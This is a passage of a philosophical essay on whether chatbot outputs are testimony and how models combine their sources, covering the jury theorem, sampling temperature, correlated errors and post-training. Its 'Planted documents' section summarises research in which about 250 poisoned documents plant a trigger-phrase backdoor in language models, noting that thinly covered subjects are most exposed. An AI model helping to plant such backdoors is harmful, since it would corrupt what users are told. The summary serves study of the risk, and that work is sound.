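Bell assumes that current AIs lack genuine mental states, and says that if this turned out to be wrong, one could treat them simply as testifiers. His method doesn't depend on the assumption, because he examines what AIs do, not what they are made of. He accepts that the method therefore gives little direct help with questions about how a model is built, such as what kind of post-training it needs before its answers justify belief.

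### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that nobody testifies when a machine produces a statement, unless a person vouches for it. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. On this view, someone who asserts that an object is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't really made the claim.

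People can blame a speaker who fails to honour such a commitment. Sparrow and Flenady therefore infer that only a being that can be morally responsible can assert anything. Like most writers on the ethics of AI, they hold that machines can't be responsible, so they conclude that machines can't assert anything. Their explanation is that people can hold something responsible only if they can imagine it feeling remorse, and that people rely on faces, voices and bodies to tell real remorse from pretence. Nobody could do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. But Sparrow and Flenady say their argument doesn't depend on this explanation, only on the claim that machines aren't responsible.

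Sparrow and Flenady compare a chatbot to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor, but she can't treat the parrot as having claimed that the thing is red, with all that such a claim implies. They think a machine's output can serve as a justification only if a person, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, takes responsibility for it. If someone challenges the output, "the machine said so" is no defence. They think people overlook the need for such a person because somebody has already vouched for most machines.

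At one point they write that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" without a person to vouch for it. Their parrot example doesn't support a claim that strong, since they grant that the squawk is evidence of something red. They also grant that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track some fact, and form beliefs on that basis, provided the person takes responsibility for doing so. A user who has spent a year checking a chatbot's answers about drug doses against a pharmacist's can therefore vouch for it to herself on that subject. The lack of anyone to vouch for the answer is most serious for someone who asks about wine for the first time. She has no such record, and the company tells her to check the answer. Even if a court later holds the company liable, that gives her no reason to believe the answer now.

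A mathematical proof can provide another basis for accepting a model's answer. Someone who works through Claude's proof about invariant subspaces doesn't need anyone to vouch for Claude, because the steps themselves give reasons to accept the result.

The premise about moral responsibility doesn't depend on how capable models are, but a footnote supporting it does. According to the footnote, ChatGPT could "report" that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light, and so might not possess the concept of red. Models can now act as well as write, by running software and carrying out long tasks, which weakens the contrast between tracing the connections between concepts and acting on them. The footnote's other point, that nobody could hold the system responsible for failing to stop, is unaffected.

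### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that, strictly speaking, a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models don't have. This is a stronger claim than that models don't assert anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean the animal or a cricket bat. Suppose she thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and understands her that way. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, since sounds and marks could belong to any number of possible languages and something about the speaker has to determine which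 one she is using. The intention doesn't have to be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

To support the second premise, they look at how models process text. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are chosen for efficiency rather than meaning, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector for "bat", they write, is the same whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment. The same design can process proteins or brain scans, so they see nothing in the model that marks its vectors as standing for words. Because training rewards predicting tokens throughout, any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

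The first of these points describes only the start of the process. In the transformer design that most models use, later layers adjust each vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" is represented differently in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a difference between vectors is still not an intention to refer to an animal. But they can no longer argue that the model lacks the information to tell the two meanings apart. Their description of training is also incomplete for current chatbots. Developers reward these chatbots for correct answers and completed tasks, and many of them learn from images as well as text. The second premise therefore depends much more on facts about models than the first does.

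Critics have attacked the first premise too. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do.

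Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can still learn from chatbots, despite this conclusion. If an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to look like the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this "ersatz meaning" and think users give it to a chatbot's output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot names the bat, she takes this to be the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and she can gain knowledge this way. They also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, because the copier preserves her text. By the same reasoning, a passage that a chatbot quotes word for word from a web page should keep its author's meaning.

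Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong, a user gains little assurance because, as Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, a model may refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable claims about them.

### Fake testimony and make-believe

Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker of the trust view) coined the term "fake testimony" for railway announcements and automated telephone messages that sound like a person making statements. In *Real and Fake Testimony* (Fricker, 2023), the abstract of an Oxford talk, she applies the term to satnavs, voice assistants and ChatGPT. Their makers intend them to inform people, and they do so by imitating an intentional act of communication when no such act takes place. She treats it as a further question whether this difference in kind from real testimony also affects how people gain knowledge.

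In 2015 she had answered that question for recorded announcements. A traveller who learns that an automatic system produced the announcement still has her reason for believing it, because that reason never depended on somebody speaking at that moment. This answer is less convincing for a chatbot, because its maker, unlike a railway, can't foresee what it will state. So the argument that the output is fake testimony carries over from announcements to chatbots more easily than the reassurance does. That argument assumes that real testimony requires an intention to communicate, so a future model that had such intentions could be a real testifier.

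Fictionalists about chatbots hold that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker, much as readers of Arthur Conan Doyle talk about what Sherlock Holmes thinks. For users to gain knowledge from a chatbot, its claims must also be able to apply outside the game, so that a user who plays along with the paragraph about wine may come to believe something about real hearts. Fictionalists compare this to how scientists can learn from a scientific model or a measuring device without thinking that it has told them anything.

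The comparison with fiction is helpful, but it doesn't justify trusting a chatbot's claims. A novel can be convincing about Victorian London and wrong about its streets, so success within the pretence is no reason to believe a claim outside it. That reason has to come from the chatbot's reliability, as with a measuring device. Fictionalism also assumes that users are pretending. This is plausible for someone who would agree, if asked, that nobody is there, but some users sincerely believe that the chatbot means what it writes, and they are mistaken rather than pretending. The view doesn't depend on any particular limit to what models can do, though pretence may describe users less accurately as chatbots become more lifelike.

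### Text with nobody behind it

The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". It focuses more on what readers lose than on definitions. It argues that people read one another's words to engage with the thinking that produced them, so two identical texts can deserve different responses. Someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it. Others can track how often she is right about a subject, ask what she meant, find out where she heard it, and put her in touch with someone who contradicts her.

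It also warns about claims with no traceable source. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, both may be repeating what Eve told them, so the two accusations may have a single source. A listener can find this out by asking them, but a chatbot's summary can make such repetition look like a consensus, and its reader has no one to ask.

The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as if they had written it. If a friend sends the paragraph about wine without mentioning the chatbot, the recipient may think the friend has looked into the matter. The essay concedes that models might have minds, but its argument holds even if they do, because the text would still not be the friend's testimony. This is the essay's most practical point, and it assumes only that people take what someone sends them as that person's own word.

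Other parts of the essay rely on a description of models in 2025 that is now out of date. It says that no mind behind the text investigates anything, and that the text won't correct itself, run experiments or work through contradictions. But Claude spent days on the invariant subspace problem and changed its approach after reading another construction. Someone using a chatbot directly can also ask follow-up questions, although the reader of a forwarded paragraph can't. The point about reputation needs qualifying too. A model may have nothing to lose, but others can still track how often it is right. Iizuka notes that this is in one way easier than with a person, because many people use the same chatbot and can share what they notice.

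### Reading an answer like a gauge

If no one is speaking, the user might treat the answer as an instrument reading. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at half believes the tank is half full because the fuel level causes the needle's position, not because she thinks the gauge has told her so. On Ernest Sosa's account, such a belief is justified if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the person has a reason to assume so, such as its past success or someone's recommendation.

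Freiman objects that this kind of account suits a fuel gauge but not a machine that uses sentences, because it assesses the device and the user's eyesight but not the content displayed, which in a chatbot's case might be sexist or misleading. Freiman adds that it treats the user as isolated, although the output depends on software and on data from many people. Neither objection seems to defeat the account. A departure board displays sentences, and passengers can ask how often they are true without supposing that the board speaks. A greater difficulty is that a chatbot covers many subjects. A fuel gauge measures one thing, so its accuracy on Monday is good evidence of its accuracy on Tuesday, but a chatbot's accuracy on capital cities is little evidence of its accuracy on heart disease.

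Freiman and Miller also objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even an atomic clock deviates slightly from the ideal second, so if justification required a perfectly reliable instrument, nobody could learn the time from a clock. Iizuka replies that people interpret what instruments show. Someone who sees a clock at 1:55:06 correctly believes that it is about five to two, and someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is about 1:45. The instrument therefore needs to be stable, meaning that its output has a constant relation to the world. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless because it lacks that constant relation.

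Iizuka notes that people can treat human words in the same way. If a man who sees every colour reversed says that the sky is yellow, a researcher who has studied him can conclude that it is blue. Iizuka therefore proposes to classify beliefs by how the hearer treats the source, not by what the source is. A user who takes a chatbot's answer at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while a user who infers something else from the answer treats it as an instrument. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for the philosophical term "defeat", such as one for losing a lawsuit. A translator who knows this can substitute the right word and get a good translation even though ChatGPT is unreliable. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot tends to present disputed medical questions as settled could read "doctors agree" as "many texts state".

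For answers that users take at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model of how they might filter out errors. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's claim is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that the user believes it, is

*P*(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

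If the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the claims she accepts are true. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to 60 percent. If fluent errors fool her so often that she judges correctly only 40 percent of the time, it drops to 50 percent, and she would do better to accept everything. Iizuka warns that people may have learned to detect human falsehoods by signs that chatbots don't give. This filtering works better for an expert checking a translation than for a layperson asking about wine, who came to the chatbot because she couldn't judge the matter herself.

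The translation errors date from 2023 and are poor evidence about current models. Iizuka's approach depends on a more general premise, that a chatbot's quirks are stable enough to learn. Those quirks can change suddenly, as a clock's rarely do, because the company may replace the model overnight. A correction that suited the old version could then introduce a mistake.

### What the answer changes for a user

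Several of these disputes are about the word "testimony". Suppose a chatbot with a good record on medical questions writes that moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart, and a user believes it. Green would call her belief testimonial, Freiman would call it technology-based, and Elizabeth Fricker would add that the testimony is fake. All three can agree on how the answer was produced and what evidence supports it. *Chatting with Bots* would classify the answer as a proto-assertion, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would attribute its meaning to her own pretence. None of these descriptions gives her a reason to be more or less confident in the answer.

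Whether a chatbot counts as a testifier or an instrument can matter, but only on some theories of testimony. According to anti-reductionism, a hearer may believe a speaker by default, as the traveller believes the passer-by's directions. Sosa holds that a person who trusts an instrument needs some basis for thinking it reliable. An anti-reductionist may therefore let a first-time user believe the paragraph about wine if the chatbot counts as a testifier, but not if it counts as an instrument. A reductionist requires the user to have positive reasons in either case.

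The disagreement about responsibility also affects how much reason a user has to believe a chatbot. If Miranda Fricker is right that a speaker's commitment is itself a reason to believe, and Butlin and Viebahn or Sparrow and Flenady are right that a model can't make one, then the user has one less reason to believe the chatbot than a patient has to believe a cardiologist who says the same thing. On the statement view, the user has as much reason as the patient, provided the chatbot is as reliable as the cardiologist.

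Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a related question in a footnote but don't answer it. They ask whether wrongly thinking that chatbots make assertions defeats people's justification for relying on them. Elizabeth Fricker's example of the traveller suggests that the answer depends on why they believe the chatbot. A reader who believed the paragraph because the chatbot had done well on similar questions can go on believing it after learning that nobody was speaking. But if she believed it because the chatbot seemed sincere and concerned about her health, she has lost her reason for believing it and should look for another before drinking the wine.

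## Does a model combine its sources in a way that tracks the truth?

On the statement view, an answer deserves belief if it is reliable, whoever is speaking. A recalled answer about wine and the heart draws on thousands of pages, some by cardiologists and some by people who sell wine. Combining these pages could give a better answer than any one of them, or it could repeat a mistake that most of them share. The outcome depends on how the writers reached their views, and on how training and sampling turn many texts into one answer.

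### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a crowd in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *p*. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

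where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If three people are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, a little more often than any one of them. The advantage grows quickly with the size of the group.

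| Number of sources | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | All copy one source that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 60% |
| 11 | about 75% | about 25% | 60% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% | 60% |

The theorem works in reverse when each source is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, adding more sources makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. This can happen when a misconception is widespread.

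Many sources that copy one source are no more reliable than the original. If 101 web pages all repeat one newspaper article, their majority is right exactly as often as the article. The same is true if only 51 of them repeat it, because they outvote the other 50. Sources can also share an error without copying. Critics of older research on moderate drinking point out that many studies counted people who had quit alcohol because of illness as non-drinkers, which made drinkers look healthier by comparison. Twenty studies with this flaw don't provide twenty independent reasons to believe that wine protects the heart.

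The 50 percent threshold applies only to questions with two possible answers. Suppose a question has one right answer and forty wrong ones. Each source picks the right answer 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. In a large group, the right answer then gets about 20 percent of the votes and each wrong answer gets about 2 percent, so the right answer is the most popular even though about four in five sources are wrong.

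A language model's training text only partly meets the theorem's conditions. Developers remove duplicate pages, which helps, but the filter can miss a reworded press release. Some developers, including the Olmo team, then repeat the pages that score highest for quality. This gives those pages more influence on the model without adding evidence for what they state.

### Sampling as a vote

If 60 percent of relevant texts give one answer, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third, a model that imitated those texts perfectly would give the three answers with the same probabilities. Whether users see this spread depends on a setting called the temperature, *T*. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigns to answer *i*, the probability that it gives this answer is

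*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the leading answer appears 60 percent of the time. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, so the three answers appear 78, 20 and 2 percent of the time. As *T* approaches 0, the leading answer appears every time, so a user who asked the question a hundred times would not learn that four texts in ten disagreed.

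This is an idealisation, mainly because post-training changes the weights, so the probabilities in a finished chatbot no longer match the shares of texts that gave each answer. Temperature also applies to each token, not to whole answers, and users can't always control it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers at a requested temperature of 0. For 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the request did not reduce the spread of answers.

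A low temperature hides minority answers, but it can also make a model more accurate than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model which perfectly imitates a mixture of experts cannot beat the best of them at *T* = 1, because its average score is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. At a temperature close to 0, the model instead picks the answer with the highest combined probability across the experts, which amounts to a majority vote.

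Researchers used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained small models to predict the next move in about a billion human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the board position. Each model learned only from players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

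Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players often make reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players make different blunders, so a vote removes many of them. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

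The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, and they found less variety in common positions. If they are right, the failure illustrates Condorcet's independence condition, because a vote can't correct mistakes that the voters share. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. Claude's proof about invariant subspaces therefore needs a different explanation, since no majority of mathematicians had written it down.

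### Specialists, and facts that no one had put together

The people who write about alcohol have different expertise, unlike chess players, who all play the same game. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to sources of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained a model on the paragraphs. Because the world was fictional, the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else.

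In the first experiment, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and got the rest wrong in their own way, so each question had one right answer and many scattered wrong ones. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so a vote will not always help. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In the second experiment, the team gave the experts different specialities and varied how often they wrote about other subjects. With enough experts who kept to their specialities, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. Its accuracy fell as experts wrote more often about other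 subjects.

It is plausible that a model combines its sources in a way that tracks the truth on subjects that few people but specialists write about, such as heart valve repair. This is doubtful for the health effects of wine, a subject that also attracts columnists, wine merchants and wine drinkers, many of whom write more than cardiologists do.

The third experiment tested whether a model could combine facts from different experts. To name the birthplace of a company's founder, for example, a model might need one expert's knowledge of who founded the company and another's of where that person was born. A larger model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it wrote down the intermediate step. Since no expert had the answer, the model derived it from facts the experts had written instead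 of counting votes, and the answer's reliability depended on those facts being correct.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Combining several claims raises a problem that the jury theorem does not cover. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke its terms (Q).

| | P: there was a valid contract | Q: the defendant broke its terms | P and Q: the defendant is liable |
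|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of judges can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q", even though each judge is consistent. Philosophers call the study of such cases judgement aggregation. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a rule allows the judges any consistent views and treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

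A court can avoid the contradiction by choosing a procedure in advance. It can vote on P and Q and derive the verdict from the results, which makes this defendant liable, or vote only on liability, which clears the defendant. The people who wrote a model's training text never chose a procedure, so the result may depend on how the model produces its answer.

Suppose the texts about wine divide as the judges do. One group of authors thinks that studies find fewer heart attacks among moderate drinkers and that those studies compare similar people. A second group accepts the finding but thinks the comparison is unfair, and a third thinks the comparison is fair but denies the finding. A model that recalled the most common answer to each question would give the answers that the finding is real, the comparison is fair, and there is no fair evidence of a benefit. If it instead derived the third answer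 from the first two, it would conclude that there is fair evidence of a benefit. A reasoning model may detect the contradiction, but it then has to resolve it in a way that the authors never agreed on.

### Frequency

Experiments can test whether a model's answer depends on how many of its sources support it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in an Olmo model's training text with how well the model recalled them at six points during training. The more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this relationship grew stronger as training went on. This shows that repetition helps a model learn a fact, but it doesn't show what happens when texts disagree.

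Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied disagreement directly by training models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one generated by a program. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50 percent share.

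When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59 percent of comparisons. This advantage is real but modest, and smaller models trained on the same text did not show it. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the model preferred the correct solution in 48.8 percent of comparisons, so training had not favoured the truth. (Krestnikov attributes the slight shortfall from 50 percent to the wrong solutions being shorter.) The same contrast appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The model also preferred the false solution more often as the false rule became more common, in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed it and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

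Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia. When names were swapped consistently in half the training paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models showed no preference for the true paragraphs. An exception in the mathematical experiments was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The model gave solutions that followed this rule somewhat less probability than correct ones, and Krestnikov could not establish why.

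These results fit the jury theorem well. Random errors resemble the scattered mistakes of independent sources, while a consistent false rule resembles a mistake that many sources share. The models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones, which also go through post-training and can reason about a contradiction. But the experiment gives a reason to worry more about an error shared by a whole literature than about an occasional unreliable source.

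### Reliability

A reader who finds one date of birth in a newspaper and another in a novel will usually believe the newspaper. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do something similar. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birthplaces, universities, employers and so on. The two versions differed in style but appeared equally often. After training a Llama 2 model on both, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

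The model preferred the style of newspapers to that of novels in 64 percent of cases and to that of social media in 61 percent. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in about 60 percent. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models of another family, and both preferences also appeared in Chinese models.

The team then investigated where these preferences came from. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often further texts supported each group. The model favoured neither group when support was equal, but when one group had more support, the model came to favour it even about people whom the further texts didn't cover. The researchers also reversed the original preference for newspaper style over novels by making the novel-style biographies agree with most of the other texts.

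So the model learned to recognise agreement with the majority. This is a sensible guide to reliability if the majority is usually right. It does more than count votes, because a source that has agreed with others on many subjects gains influence on new ones. But it works against a source that is right when most others are wrong. A researcher who discovered a flaw in the standard studies of alcohol would look unreliable by this measure until enough others had repeated the discovery.

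Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested reliability more clearly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Definitions from one source always matched the answers, while those from the other never did. They then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without questions and answers to show which were right.

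When the team later asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. But when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did best with definitions from a source it had never seen before, even better than with the reliable source, and they could not explain why.

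In a related experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. Other training examples matched one publication's descriptions more often than the other's, and the models learned to answer as the more reliable publication would.

So models can learn which sources to rely on, but in these experiments the training data contained evidence of which sources were right. For many real questions, the only such evidence is what other people have written. Training can then teach a model to discount a novel or a careless forum post, but teaching it to discount an error that reputable sources share is much harder.

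A model may also learn to favour what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by showing models claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so more training on human text does not by itself teach a model to distinguish what is true from what merely sounds true.

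Repetition also affects answers based on retrieved text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models preferred institutional sources, but that just repeating a less credible source could reverse this preference.

### Planted documents

A few hundred malicious documents can compromise a language model, which suggests that models don't mostly follow the majority of their sources. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to compromise all of them, although the largest model had seen far more ordinary text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, but the study found that the number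 of documents matters instead.

The attack created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. This probably explains why so few documents sufficed. Hardly any ordinary text contains the trigger, so there is almost nothing to contradict the planted documents about what should follow it. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 pages could change what a model writes about wine and the heart, a subject that thousands of other pages cover. The danger is greater for subjects on which little has been written, such as a new supplement, a small company or a private individual, because a few dozen pages by one author may make up most of the text about them.

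### Errors that models share

A user who doubts one chatbot might ask two more and believe any answer that at least two of them give. By the jury theorem, this should help if the chatbots are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' mistakes are independent, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

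In one collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched about 13 percent of the time. In a second collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

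An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others 36 did.

Comparing models with random guessing makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even people who had never met would agree on those more often than chance predicts. The answer key may also be mistaken on some questions, so that models which agree on the "wrong" answer are right. This could partly explain why the best models agree so often, since such mistakes would account for a larger share of the questions they still get wrong. It doesn't explain why models from the same company agree more than others, which suggests that common training data and methods also contribute.

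These models are now old, but the reasons for shared errors remain. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Some also use one model to judge another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. If developers use these verdicts in post-training, they may reward errors that the two models share. So three chatbots that agree about wine give the user more evidence than one chatbot would, but less than three independent experts would.

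### Whose opinions survive post-training

Post-training can change which answer wins. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the base model. If the base model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the reward model gives it the score *r*ᵢ, the trained model gives it with probability

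*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ e^(β*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ e^(β*r*ⱼ),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the base model gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the second scores just 0.1 higher than the others. With β = 20, the probabilities become about 21, 76 and 3 percent. A slight preference among raters has turned a minority answer into the usual one, and a low temperature would then make it the only one.

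This is an improvement if the raters prefer the second answer because it is true. A correct minority can then win, which a simple vote would not allow. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters also tend to favour responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In that case, post-training reinforces the majority answer because it is familiar.

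Dierking and colleagues also examined what happens to a view when a model is trained to favour its opposite. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, to favour one side. Early in training, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions, even on topics the training had left out.

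With more training, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view. Extra training on identifying the answers restored much of the lost ability. The training was deliberately one-sided, and commercial post-training has many aims, so the effect may be weaker in real chatbots. But the result suggests that a user can't always get a dissenting view by asking for it.

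Parikh's census of 105 models shows how narrow the answers of commercial chatbots can be. Parikh asked 96 questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree," so agreement among the models could not be a sign of accuracy. For 20 of the questions, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers people had given in an earlier study. On average, the most popular answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers but only 36 percent of people's. "Oak" accounted for 95 percent of the models' trees and 31 percent of people's. Popular second choices almost disappeared. When asked for a fruit, about 14 percent of people named an orange, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange."

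Word frequency alone does not explain how often the models gave the same answer. On average across the categories, the leading answer made up 63 percent of responses. It would have made up 12 percent if the models had chosen among their answers according to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. The largest change came when developers trained the base model on example answers. In one Olmo model, this step raised the share of answers that matched the most popular one from 23 to 54 percent. The base model had often ranked that answer first already, so post-training mostly raised its probability.

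Other research has found similar but not uniform results. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones only after post-training, and that more post-training examples reduced the variety further. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can make a model's output less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

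It is harder to establish whose opinions remain. The models in Parikh's comparison did not simply adopt the outlook of the people in it, who were American undergraduates around 2004. Asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. The best-known study of political and social questions is by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who in 2023 compared models' answers with American opinion polls. They found that some post-trained models leaned left, and that the models reflected the views of people over 65 particularly poorly. Parikh also cites research in which all 27 models tested gave a narrower range of claims than a web search.

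None of this shows that the surviving opinions are false. On a factual question, a narrow range of answers is good if the evidence supports them. Measures of variety don't show whether it does, or which views have gone missing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that a model's answers could remain highly varied while whole viewpoints disappeared from them. For example, a chatbot might describe the risks and pleasures of wine in a hundred different ways and never mention that some doctors advise against drinking any.

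## When believing an answer is warranted

A user who reads a chatbot's paragraph about wine can't see whether training removed the scattered mistakes in its sources or amplified a shared one. She has to use what is on her screen and what she already knows about the chatbot to decide whether to believe the paragraph. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), asks when a user may believe an answer without confirming it elsewhere. He applies an everyday standard of belief. If an online shop lists a product as out of stock, he believes it and acts on it, though it would not shock him to learn that the site was wrong.

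### Five ways to check a source

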